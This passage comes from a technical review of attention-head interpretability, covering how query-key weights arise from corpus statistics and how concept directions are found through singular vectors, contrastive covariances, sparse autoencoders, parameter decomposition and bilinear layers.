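The proof relies on chance variation in the training data. At least one combination of task and item must have a number of training examples that differs from the average by half a percent or more. In the simulation, each combination has 50 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so differences much larger than half a percent are normal. With a million examples per combination, the standard deviation would be 0.1% of the average. The theorem sets no upper limit on the size of the training set, but this step of its proof fails for very large sets, and more data might well shrink the harmful terms.

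The second is that the advantage of questions comes partly from the design. One token of the question is exactly the task direction, and the head cannot attend to the last word, which contains the item, whereas tokens in real language models can usually attend to themselves. Bu and colleagues also point out that the task vector found in real models doesn't exactly match the representation of a word like "capital", and that real token vectors change during training while those in their model are fixed. As in the 2024 paper, the simulation doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems, which would require at least 28,000 dimensions even with the most generous constants.

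If the head learns only the task terms, the model can handle items it has never seen. Proposition 3.4 allows new item directions orthogonal to all the old ones, because the last word already supplies its item and the head doesn't need a learned term for it. The 2024 model could only recombine the distinctions it had been trained on. New task directions must still be mixtures of old ones with non-negative weights.

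### Three statistics of a text

Artificial data make it easy to tell which directions matter. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead derive the weights early in training from word counts in ordinary text. Their model has several attention layers with one head each, and no other hidden layers. Each token has its own axis in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, but a vocabulary of 3,000 words needs 3,000 dimensions. The query-key matrix is trained as a single matrix, which avoids the arbitrary signs and rotations of separate query and key matrices.

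Three tables of numbers, each with one row and one column per token, describe the text:

- The *bigram mapping* $\bar B$ records which token directly follows which. Its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is $P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - P(i)/|V|$, where $P(i)$ is the frequency of $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes next after $i$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The subtraction makes each row add up to zero.
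- The *interchangeability mapping* $\Sigma_{\bar B} = \bar B^\top \bar B$ records which tokens tend to follow the same tokens. "Happy" and "sad" score highly, since the same words come before both.
- The *context mapping* $\bar\Phi$ records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text when a given token comes up. If $k$ tokens precede it, each counts for $1/k$. The formula then averages over positions and subtracts a constant from each column so that it adds up to zero.

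In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the bigram mapping links "red" to "ball" and "truck", and the context mapping links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat". Im and colleagues chose these from each word's 30 strongest links, so the examples do not show how often the links make sense.

#### A four-word text

Take a text that repeats "the cat ran the dog ran" forever. "The" and "ran" each make up a third of it, and "cat" and "dog" a sixth each. "The" is followed by "cat" half of the time, so the entry for this pair is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. With rows and columns in the order the, cat, dog, ran, the whole table is

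$$\bar B = \frac{1}{24}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 2 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 3 \\ 6 & -2 & -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Now start a model with all weights at zero. It gives every next word a probability of 25%. The error at each position is therefore the correct next word minus 25% of everything, and the first training step adds the average outer product of this error with the current word. That average is exactly $\bar B$, so after one step the final output matrix is $\eta \bar B$. (This matrix turns the residual stream into predictions. The paper calls it $W_O$, but it isn't the output matrix of a head.)

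With $\eta = 1$, the model now gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 27% each after "the", and the other two words 23% each. It has begun to learn the bigrams, but the correct probabilities are 50% each for "cat" and "dog".

The interchangeability mapping comes from the columns of $\bar B$. The columns for "cat" and "dog" are identical, so the entry for this pair is 10/576, the same as for "cat" with itself. The entry for "cat" with "the" is −14/576, and for "cat" with "ran" it is −6/576. The mapping does not distinguish "cat" from "dog" because nothing in this text tells them apart.

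### How the statistics enter the weights

The other matrices start changing later. A value matrix gets no useful signal while the output matrix is zero, so it first changes at the second step. The query-key matrix gets no useful signal until the value matrix has an effect, so it first changes at the third step.

At the second step, attention is still uniform, so a head passes on the average of all tokens so far, which is why the context mapping contains $1/k$. The value matrix becomes proportional to $\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$. Applied to "pond", the first factor gives words that tend to have "pond" in their context, such as "fish", and the second gives words that often come right before those. The output matrix then maps these to words that often follow them. Together the two matrices raise the probability of "fish" and of words interchangeable with it.

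The query-key matrix becomes proportional to a table $\bar Q$, which combines all three statistics:

1. At each position, score every available token by how much attending to it would support the correct next word, using $\Sigma_{\bar B}\bar\Phi$.
2. Subtract the average score, since softmax responds only to differences, and divide by the number of available tokens.
3. Assign each result to the pair made up of the current token and the token it might attend to, and average over the text.

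An entry of $\bar Q$ is therefore large if one token helps predict what follows another. A head with this matrix attends to the tokens that are most useful for predicting the next token, given how its value matrix transforms them.

For $s$ training steps and texts of $T$ tokens, Theorem 4.1 gives the following:

| Matrix | Leading term | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | $s\eta\,\bar B$ | $3s^2\eta^2$ |
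| Value, in every layer | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ | $12s^3\eta^3$ |
| Query-key, in every layer | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$ | $13s^5\eta^5\,T$ |

Each error is the norm of the difference between the actual matrix and its leading term. A similar formula describes the position encoding. The result holds whether the weights start at zero or at very small Gaussian values, so it describes individual runs. All layers have the same leading terms, and any specialisation comes later.

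The theorem applies only for

$$s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\min\!\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\; \frac{1}{12L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers, texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, as in the paper's main experiment, this allows five steps. By then the coefficients of the three leading terms are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002. The attention scores are so small that every head still attends almost uniformly.

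The error bound for the query-key matrix is also too loose to be informative in this setting. After five steps it is about 0.000025, more than a thousand times the coefficient of $\bar Q$, and the norm of $\bar Q$ is at most about 5, so even a query-key matrix of zeros would satisfy the inequality. The bound becomes useful with a zero start and a much smaller learning rate, but the version for Gaussian starts requires $\eta \ge 1/T$, which rules out a learning rate that small. The evidence that real query-key matrices look like $\bar Q$ therefore has to come from experiments.

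### The test on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained the three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared each trained matrix with its leading term by cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and ignores its overall scale. The square of the cosine is the share of the trained matrix's squared norm that lies along the leading term. An unrelated random matrix of the same dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 with the leading term.

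With the learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosines over 100 passes through the data (about 3,200 steps) were 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. The theorem covers only five steps. A version with 10,000 word pieces instead of whole words gave similar cosines over ten passes.

The model had learned little when these high cosines were measured. Its total training, counted as steps times learning rate, matches only the first ten passes of a second run with a learning rate of 0.05. In the second run, all cosines were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, while the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35.

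A model that guesses evenly among 3,000 words has a loss of 8.00. A loss of 5.35 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210 words, so even the faster run ends fairly early in training. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the squared norm lies outside the leading term, so the corpus statistics still explain far more of the matrix than chance would, but no longer most of it.

### The comparison with Pythia

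For a real language model, Im and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, which has saved checkpoints from throughout its training. They couldn't compare its matrices with the formulas directly because its vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of its residual stream, and it has many heads per layer and other hidden layers.

They ran each token through the model on its own and recorded its vector before and after every layer. In each layer, they averaged the query-key matrices of all heads and multiplied the average on both sides by the recorded token vectors, which gave a table of attention scores between tokens. They computed $\bar Q$ and the other statistics from 100,000 samples of web text. They compared covariance matrices, which record how similarly the entries for any two tokens vary across a table.

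Covariances are a sensible choice for the token vectors because they don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream and let us compare vectors of different lengths. Early in training, the vectors closely matched the predicted value term in all layers. Repeating the experiment with a different collection of web text gave very similar results.

The attention scores also matched well early on, except in the first layer. This evidence is weaker because the average over heads only summarises a layer, and the plain product of key and query matrices leaves out Pythia's rotary position encoding. Taking covariances also loses information that matters for attention. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, although the head would then attend least to the tokens it used to attend to most.

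The chance level is also unclear. The cosine between two covariance matrices is never negative, and it can be large even when the matrices are unrelated. For example, if each matrix spreads its variance evenly over a random half of the dimensions, the expected cosine is 0.5. Shuffling the tokens in one of the matrices would give a suitable baseline. Similarity in some heads did rise during training, which a fixed chance level wouldn't explain.

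Later in training, the weights drifted away from the corpus statistics, starting with the earlier layers. Im and colleagues also looked at individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 took longest to approach the predicted term, while those in layer 13 were the first to diverge from one another. This fits the theory that heads start from a common point and then specialise, but the theory doesn't predict what they specialise in.

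### Where weights come from and what they do

In the small model, the match between weights and word counts supports a causal explanation of where the weights came from. The derivation shows how the counts produce the first updates, and the experiment shows that the resulting pattern persists. For Pythia, this explanation is plausible early in training but becomes less complete as the weights drift.

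A finished model can do its work with a part of the matrix that hardly affects the cosine. The worked example for the 2024 model shows how extreme this can get. Its query matrix started as 0.1 times the identity, and training raised two of its 1,000 coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4. The cosine between the trained matrix and the starting matrix is

$$\frac{998 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{998 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.4^2}} \approx 0.99 .$$

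The change was almost zero by this measure, but together with the same change in the key matrix, it made the head attend almost only to the correct examples.

The reverse also happens, and Im and colleagues provide the example themselves. In the model from the faster run, they removed the leading term from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again:

| Matrix without its leading term | Loss |
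|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.349 |
| Query-key, first layer | 5.350 |
| Query-key, second layer | 5.352 |
| Query-key, third layer | 5.361 |
| Value, first layer | 6.192 |
| Value, second layer | 6.526 |
| Value, third layer | 6.520 |
| Final output | 8.287 |

The leading term makes up about half or more of each query-key matrix by squared norm, but removing it barely changes the loss. The paper's explanation is that attention weights receive the smallest updates and so have had little influence so far. Removing the leading term from the value or output matrices raises the loss substantially. For the output matrix, it makes the model worse than guessing evenly among all 3,000 words. This difference could not be seen from the cosines, which were all above 0.7.

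Changing the training data would test the account of origins more directly. If the link between "pond" and "fish" comes from the context mapping, retraining on stories in which these words never appear together should weaken it by the amount the formula predicts. A correct prediction would be good evidence about how the link got into the weights, but testing whether the finished model relies on it would still require an ablation.

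## Choosing directions when the concepts are not known

In a real language model, unlike in the artificial data of Bu and colleagues, the analyst has to find the concept directions. There are several places to look:

| Source of the directions | What it takes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of the query-key matrix | One quick calculation per head | The concepts a head matches are nearly orthogonal and differ in strength |
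| Vocabulary vectors | Nothing beyond the model itself | The layer works with concepts that resemble single tokens |
| Contrasting examples | A few thousand prompts | The analyst already knows which concepts to look for |
| A learned dictionary | Training a second, wide network on the model's vectors | Each vector is a sum of a few concepts, and the dictionary contains the right ones |
| Learned weight components | A long optimisation over the whole model | Only a small part of the weights matters for any one token |

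### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The cheapest option uses only the weights. If the query-key matrix is $M = \sum_r \sigma_r\, p_r q_r^\top$, the attention score splits into one term per singular value:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(p_r^\top x_j)(q_r^\top x_i)$$

A term is large only if the attending token has a large component along $q_r$ and the other token has one along $p_r$. Each pair of singular vectors may, but need not, represent two concepts that the head matches.

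Franco, Loughridge and Crovella describe how several groups used singular vectors as the directions before anyone had studied whether this was justified. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that layers pass information to each other through small subspaces defined by singular vectors, and Pan and colleagues interpreted the singular vectors of image models as pairs of interacting features. In 2025, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi switched separate functions of a single head on and off by intervening along individual singular directions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) used singular vectors to find the parts of a token's vector that cause a head to attend to it.

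Singular vectors are always orthogonal, so they can't all match concept directions that overlap. For example, with the overlapping directions from before, $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, a head with the matrix $2u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top$ has singular vectors of roughly $(0.97, 0.25)$ and $(-0.25, 0.97)$. The first has a cosine of 0.97 with concept 1. The second has a cosine of only 0.62 with concept 2, lower than the first vector's 0.78, so an analyst would find concept 1 and miss concept 2.

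Singular vectors can therefore match several concepts only if training makes those concepts nearly orthogonal.

#### A toy model with a head

To see whether this happens, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella extended the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which is trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. They added an attention head and a table of targets for how much the attention score should rise when feature $i$ is in the attending token and feature $j$ is in the other token. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together to reduce both the reconstruction error and the error in the attention pattern.

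Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposite directions. In the single-pair run described earlier, the two matched features became the singular vectors of the one large singular value. The other 18 features moved into the remaining eight dimensions, orthogonal to those two.

In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs, with targets from 26 for the strongest pair down to 7 for the weakest. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the targets. In a run with four pairs, the strongest pairs aligned first, and the singular vectors tended to move before the features did. The authors suggest that the head's singular vectors turn towards the features that matter for attention, and that these features then move away from the others because overlap makes reconstruction harder.

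Alignment was less reliable in some settings. In tests with four pairs, two failed to align when each feature was present only 3.8% of the time. Two pairs also had a cosine of 0.24 when the head had only four dimensions, although the paper describes alignment as robust there. The comparison matches features to singular vectors by rank, so the low cosine might only mean that two singular vectors had swapped places and mixed a little.

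Mixing is a risk whenever two terms have similar strengths. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and the matrix is $2aa^\top + 2bb^\top$, then $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are singular vectors, as are $a$ and $b$. The toy experiments avoid exact ties by giving every pair a different target.

#### What the theorems assume

The paper's theorems treat the head and the features separately. In the first three, the features stay fixed while the head learns, and only one pair of features matters.

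In Theorem 1, the result on overlapping features mentioned earlier, a head recovers the query-key matrix of a "teacher" head from its attention patterns. This requires unlimited data and features that span the whole space. The teacher's matrix is an outer product of two *detectors*. For a feature $x_1$ among $N$ features $x_i$ in $D$ dimensions, the detector is

$$\Sigma^{-1}x_1, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top .$$

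This extends the corrected directions from earlier to cases with more features than dimensions. In general, then, the singular vectors are the detectors rather than the features. The proof would work for any teacher matrix, so this conclusion depends on the choice of teacher. The choice is sensible for a head that should respond to one pair despite overlap.

Theorem 2 adds the condition that the features are spread evenly in all directions, which makes $\Sigma$ a multiple of the identity. The detector and feature then point in exactly the same direction.

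Theorem 3 allows small departures from an even spread. If $\Sigma$ differs from a multiple of the identity by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, for both query and key features, the angle $\theta$ between a singular vector and its feature obeys

$$\sin\theta < \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}, \qquad \tau = 4\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon^2 .$$

A departure of 5% limits the angle to about 15 degrees, and a departure of 10% to about 52 degrees. Above roughly 11%, the bound no longer limits the angle. The bound is pessimistic, though. For features in random directions, random matrix theory gives a typical cosine of about $\sqrt{1 - D/N}$ between a feature and its detector, which is 0.71 with two features per dimension and 0.95 with ten. Real token vectors are not spread evenly, and the authors acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions that are over-represented among the features.

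In Theorem 4 the weights stay fixed and the features change. If one pair is already aligned, a penalty on overlap makes the second key feature orthogonal to the first, provided this doesn't make the attention pattern less accurate. No theorem covers the situation in the simulations and in real training, where there are many pairs and the weights and features change together.

#### More concepts than the head has dimensions

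A head with 64 dimensions can't give each of 100 concept pairs its own singular vectors. In a test using a head with five dimensions and up to ten concept pairs, the strongest pairs still had their own singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the last set of singular vectors. The head can't distinguish pairs that share singular vectors, so it may match the query feature of one pair with the key feature of another.

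The toy model also has only one head. In a language model, many heads read the same residual stream, and the concepts those heads use can't all be orthogonal if there are more concepts than dimensions.

#### A test in GPT-2 and Pythia

The authors had no list of true directions for a language model, so they tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match concepts, and two tokens contain only a few concepts that the head responds to, then a few terms should make up most of the score. Softmax depends on differences between scores, so they applied the test to *relative attention*, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

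They gave Pythia-160M a text that ends "Simon decided to give a basketball to", where the correct next word is "Andrew", and examined twelve heads that earlier work had linked to this task. At the start of training, the contributions were spread over many singular directions. By the end, a few directions dominated in many of the heads, and one to four were typically enough to reach the relative attention. Most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 also needed only a few.

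A few large singular values do not fully explain the low numbers, because the largest contributions often came from among the smallest singular values, and the effect disappeared in the random rotations mentioned earlier. The first result is also one reason not to dismiss small singular values as noise.

The count of directions can make a score look simpler than it is, because counting stops as soon as the sum of some set of terms reaches the total. With contributions of 10, 8, −9 and −8, the total is 1 and the count is one, although all four terms are large. The authors also used a sparsity measure that includes every term, and it also showed contributions becoming more concentrated during training.

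Even so, sparse contributions don't prove that singular vectors align with single concepts. Suppose two orthogonal concepts $a$ and $b$ always occur together in the test texts. One singular vector halfway between them would give a perfectly sparse decomposition, even though its cosine with either concept is only 0.71. The random rotation wouldn't reveal this, because it destroys any special relation between token vectors and singular vectors, whether the relation involves single concepts or mixtures. The test also used one text for Pythia and heads that were known to matter for it.

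### Contrasting examples

If an analyst knows which concept to look for but not its direction, examples can supply the direction. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this inside a head, using the query $q = W_Q x_i$ and key $k = W_K x_j$. They average the outer product $qk^\top$ over pairs of tokens that match in the chosen concept, then over pairs that don't, and subtract:

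$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

If everything except the concept is the same on average in both groups, it cancels in $\Delta C$. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the concept's directions on the query and key sides, and the number of large singular values gives the concept's number of dimensions.

In toy heads of 8 or 16 dimensions, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the concepts fitted into the head together. When they didn't fit, the head compressed them and the method could no longer separate them properly. The toy heads also split each concept into independent coordinates, so a concept that the analyst treats as one unit may be represented as several in the head.

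The authors then studied heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a requested category out of a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, had a single direction. Exchanging two tokens' components along these five directions moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than doing the same with five random directions. Some of the attention stayed, so the heads must use other directions as well.

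A second experiment used texts that place nine items in boxes and then ask where one of them is. The heads find the right box partly by the item's place in the list, which takes two or three dimensions, and partly by its identity, which takes nine or ten. Exchanging both sets of components moved most of the attention. If the two sets overlap, the share of the score credited to each depends on which one the analyst removes first.

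The method is probably the best choice for answering a specific question about a head, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. If the two groups of examples also differ in a way the analyst overlooks, that difference becomes part of the concept's direction.

### Vocabulary vectors and learned dictionaries

The vectors of vocabulary tokens provide a ready-made list of directions with obvious labels, but a middle layer may use concepts that no single token represents.

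A learned dictionary is meant to include such concepts. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list of directions $d_k$ from the vectors a model computes on ordinary text. It has to rebuild each vector from only a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k + e$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ (zero for most features), and $e$ is the error. A *transcoder* is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

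*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* measures how much dictionaries and the vocabulary overlap. It counts a feature as token-like if the tokens the feature promotes most are a few variants of one word, such as "freezer" and "freezing". About a quarter of the features in Google's Gemma 2 models qualified, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features resembling tokens the model might output rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. Features resembling input tokens were very common in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the model. The exact shares depend on the paper's thresholds, but they suggest that vocabulary vectors are most useful near the two ends of a model, and that Llama requires a different set of token vectors at each end.

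#### Rewriting weights between features

When the concepts are dictionary features, the uncorrected coefficients from earlier are $d_k^\top M d_l$. The attention score is their sum, weighted by the features' strengths in the two tokens, plus terms containing $b$ or $e$. Other weights work the same way. If a feature writes along $d_k$ and a feature in the next layer reads along $r_l$, the connection between them through an attention head is $r_l^\top W_O W_V d_k$. These connections are called virtual weights, and many of them are misleading.

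A dictionary of 16,000 features produces 256 million feature pairs for every head, so researchers have to narrow them down. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) selected up to 10,000 pairs for each feature in the output of a GPT-2 head and turned them into rules, such as "a feature becomes active on 'then' if 'If' came earlier." Around 100 such rules described most features well, but the test only involved distinguishing a feature's strongest examples from cases where it was completely inactive, which is easier than predicting weak activity. Ranking pairs by their effect on sample texts found more of the active cases with fewer rules than ranking them by weights alone, but it also produced more false alarms.

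*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) first splits the attention score into four parts by separating the average query and key from what is specific to each token. The part with an average query and a specific key shows which tokens the head favours whatever the current token is. The part with a specific query and a specific key shows true matches. In an example text, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

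The coefficients predict behaviour. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* used the weights alone to find features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few targets. Removing such a feature while the model processed a text changed the head's attention more than removing another feature of the same length that was active at the same position. The median ratio between the two changes was at least 43 in every layer and model tested, and at least 9 for features that should attract attention from many others.

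Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of attention heads help Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answer whether a banana is yellow. A "yellow" feature on the query side and a "banana" feature on the key side raise the attention score in one group and lower it in the other, while "red" does the opposite. When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The contrast is also visible without a dictionary, since the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix are mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second.

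#### What a flawed dictionary does to the coefficients

An incomplete dictionary moves part of the score into the error terms. If it captures 80% of a concept's strength in each of two tokens, the feature pair accounts for only 64% of that concept's contribution, because the score multiplies the two strengths. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the model recognises the right option in a multiple-choice question, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

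A dictionary trained to reconstruct vectors can also miss small components that matter a lot to a head. A component of length 0.1 in a vector of length 10 makes up 0.01% of the squared length, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. But if the query-key matrix has a coefficient of 300 for that direction, the score between two tokens that both have this component rises by 3, which multiplies the odds of attention by about 20.

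A larger dictionary can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a head has a single term for "Italian" with a coefficient of 2, and the dictionary splits the concept into ten narrower features, such as Italian food and Italian football, that all point in nearly the same direction. The 10-by-10 table of coefficients then has 100 entries close to 2, and an analyst could report 100 rules when the head has only one.

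These errors are hard to tell apart from real properties of the model. Friedman and colleagues found that their rules described later layers less well and that those layers needed more rules. The heads in later layers may be more complicated, or, as they note, the dictionaries may be worse.

### Learning components of the weights directly

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, without using a dictionary of vectors. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides a network into components that are each as large as the whole network, and uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. It needs too much memory to be practical for all but small networks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses outer products as components, which take little memory, and tests their importance with random ablations.

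The latest version comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe how it works:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of outer products, which they call subcomponents, plus a remainder: $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions may overlap. The remainder makes the sum exact.
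2. Train a second network to predict, for each token, how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a factor between its predicted importance and 1. An important subcomponent has to stay on, and an unimportant one can take any value between off and on.
4. Run the model with the changed weights and measure how far its predictions move. Some runs use random factors. In others, an optimiser looks for the factors that do the most damage.
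5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to keep the predictions stable, while penalising high importance, frequent use and a large remainder.

The original model stays the same throughout. The third step matters because unimportant subcomponents have to be removable in any combination. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could miss them. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

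#### Results on a small language model

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across its 24 weight matrices, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. How well they reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Weights used | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
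| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random factors between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The loss of 2.72 means that the remainder contributes little. The other rows are less impressive, since a fairly small rise in loss can equal the improvement from most of a model's training. The decomposition also fails under a search for harmful combinations. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions had moved by 0.83 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and after 320 steps by 40. Some of the subcomponents that the method labels unimportant are therefore important. The authors expect better search methods during training to help, though they doubt that complete robustness is desirable.

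The method handled the splitting problem better than transcoders did. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used more features, and the authors confirmed that the extra features were splits of existing ones. Giving the method eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed how many it used.

#### Pairs of subcomponents in attention

Multiplying the decompositions of the query and key matrices gives one for the query-key matrix. If $W_Q = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$ and $W_K = \sum_{c'} u'_{c'} v'^\top_{c'}$, leaving out the remainders, then

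$$W_K^\top W_Q = \sum_{c,\,c'} (u'^\top_{c'} u_c)\; v'_{c'} v_c^\top .$$

This has the same form as a sum of concept terms, with directions learned from the model's behaviour. The coefficients change with the distance between tokens because the model uses rotary position encoding. In one layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use, giving 720 pairs.

One of these pairs directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. Decomposing one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several pieces. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and matches key subcomponents for "it" and "there", apparently recognising phrases such as "there is". It sometimes matches an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

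Researchers also looked for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rose to 90%, and these six suggested a plausible explanation involving a female noun and a verb that takes an object. But when an optimiser was free to switch the others partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for this risk kept 150 subcomponents. The six were enough to produce the word, but other parts of the model still affect the prediction.

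To test the directions themselves, the authors changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They chose this example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

The model is tiny by current standards, and the results depend on the penalties. Braun and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component is, and that their penalty on frequent use is only one possible substitute.

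### Bilinear layers

A matrix describes attention scores completely because they are bilinear, meaning linear in each token's vector when the other stays the same. Hidden layers usually aren't. They apply a non-linear function to each neuron, so the effect of a weight depends on the input. A bilinear layer is an alternative design that multiplies two linear readings instead:

$$h_a(x) = (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$$

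Choose a direction in the layer's output, for example the one that raises the probability of a particular token, and let $c_a$ be the amount that neuron $a$ contributes to it. The total is then

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top B\, x, \qquad B = \tfrac12\sum_a c_a\,(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top) .$$

The matrix $B$ is symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors $g_r$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, and the output becomes a weighted sum of squares:

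$$x^\top B\,x = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(g_r^\top x)^2$$

This holds exactly for every input, so the analyst can compute it from the weights without running any text.

However, the eigenvectors needn't be the model's concepts. Take a neuron that multiplies the amount of [italian] by the amount of [food], with the two directions orthogonal. Its eigenvectors are $([\text{italian}] + [\text{food}])/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $([\text{italian}] - [\text{food}])/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½. The formula is correct, but neither eigenvector is [italian] or [food], the directions the neuron reads. The formula also doesn't show which inputs occur in practice.

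Most current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two readings but apply a non-linear function to one of them. This makes the decomposition inexact, so a developer who wants an exact one has to build the model with bilinear layers.

### Directions that fit because they were fitted

Directions chosen to fit a matrix will fit it better than directions chosen in advance, even if the matrix is pure noise. In a matrix of independent random numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a term along two directions chosen in advance accounts on average for one millionth of the matrix's squared norm. The term along the top pair of singular vectors accounts for about 0.4%, which is 4,000 times as much, because those vectors are the directions that maximise this share. The chance levels calculated earlier for fixed directions therefore don't apply to directions taken from the matrix itself.

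Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to identify the right directions either. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text and marked as unimportant for all others. With only the important component switched on, it would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the model works. Their rule that unimportant components must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, excludes this case, because components left partly on would ruin the output for other texts. But if a method is trained to follow this rule, passing the same test is not independent evidence that its decomposition is correct.

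Better evidence comes from something that was not used to choose the directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained on activation vectors, not on the query-key matrix, so a large coefficient between two of its features is not guaranteed. Singular vectors are computed from the weights alone, so how real tokens line up with them is new information. A model has only one copy of each trained matrix, so an analyst cannot hold back a second sample of weights for testing, but can always hold back texts, use the coefficients to predict which tokens a head will attend to in them, and count how often the predictions are right.

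## Testing whether the remainder is noise

A concept missing from the analyst's list ends up in the remainder, so the remainder can be orthogonal to the listed concepts without being noise. Three of the tests suggested earlier help show what it contains: examining its singular values, comparing training examples with fresh ones, and deleting the remainder.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Fill a matrix of $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $n \ge m$, with independent random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out how the singular values $\nu$ of such a matrix spread out when it is large. Nearly all of them lie between two edges,

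$$\nu_\pm = \sigma\,(\sqrt n \pm \sqrt m),$$

and between the edges their density is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi \sigma^2 m\,\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)} .$$

The key matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, are 4,096 by 1,024. If their entries were random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the singular values would lie between 0.32 and 0.96. A value of 2 or 0.1 would suggest that training had strengthened or weakened a direction. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero, so only unusually large values stand out.

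The edges need adjusting for a remainder because projecting out $K$ concepts on both sides leaves $K$ singular values of exactly zero, and the others behave like those of a random matrix with $d - K$ rows and columns. With 1,000 dimensions, 104 concepts and a standard deviation of 0.03, the upper edge falls from 1.90 to 1.80.

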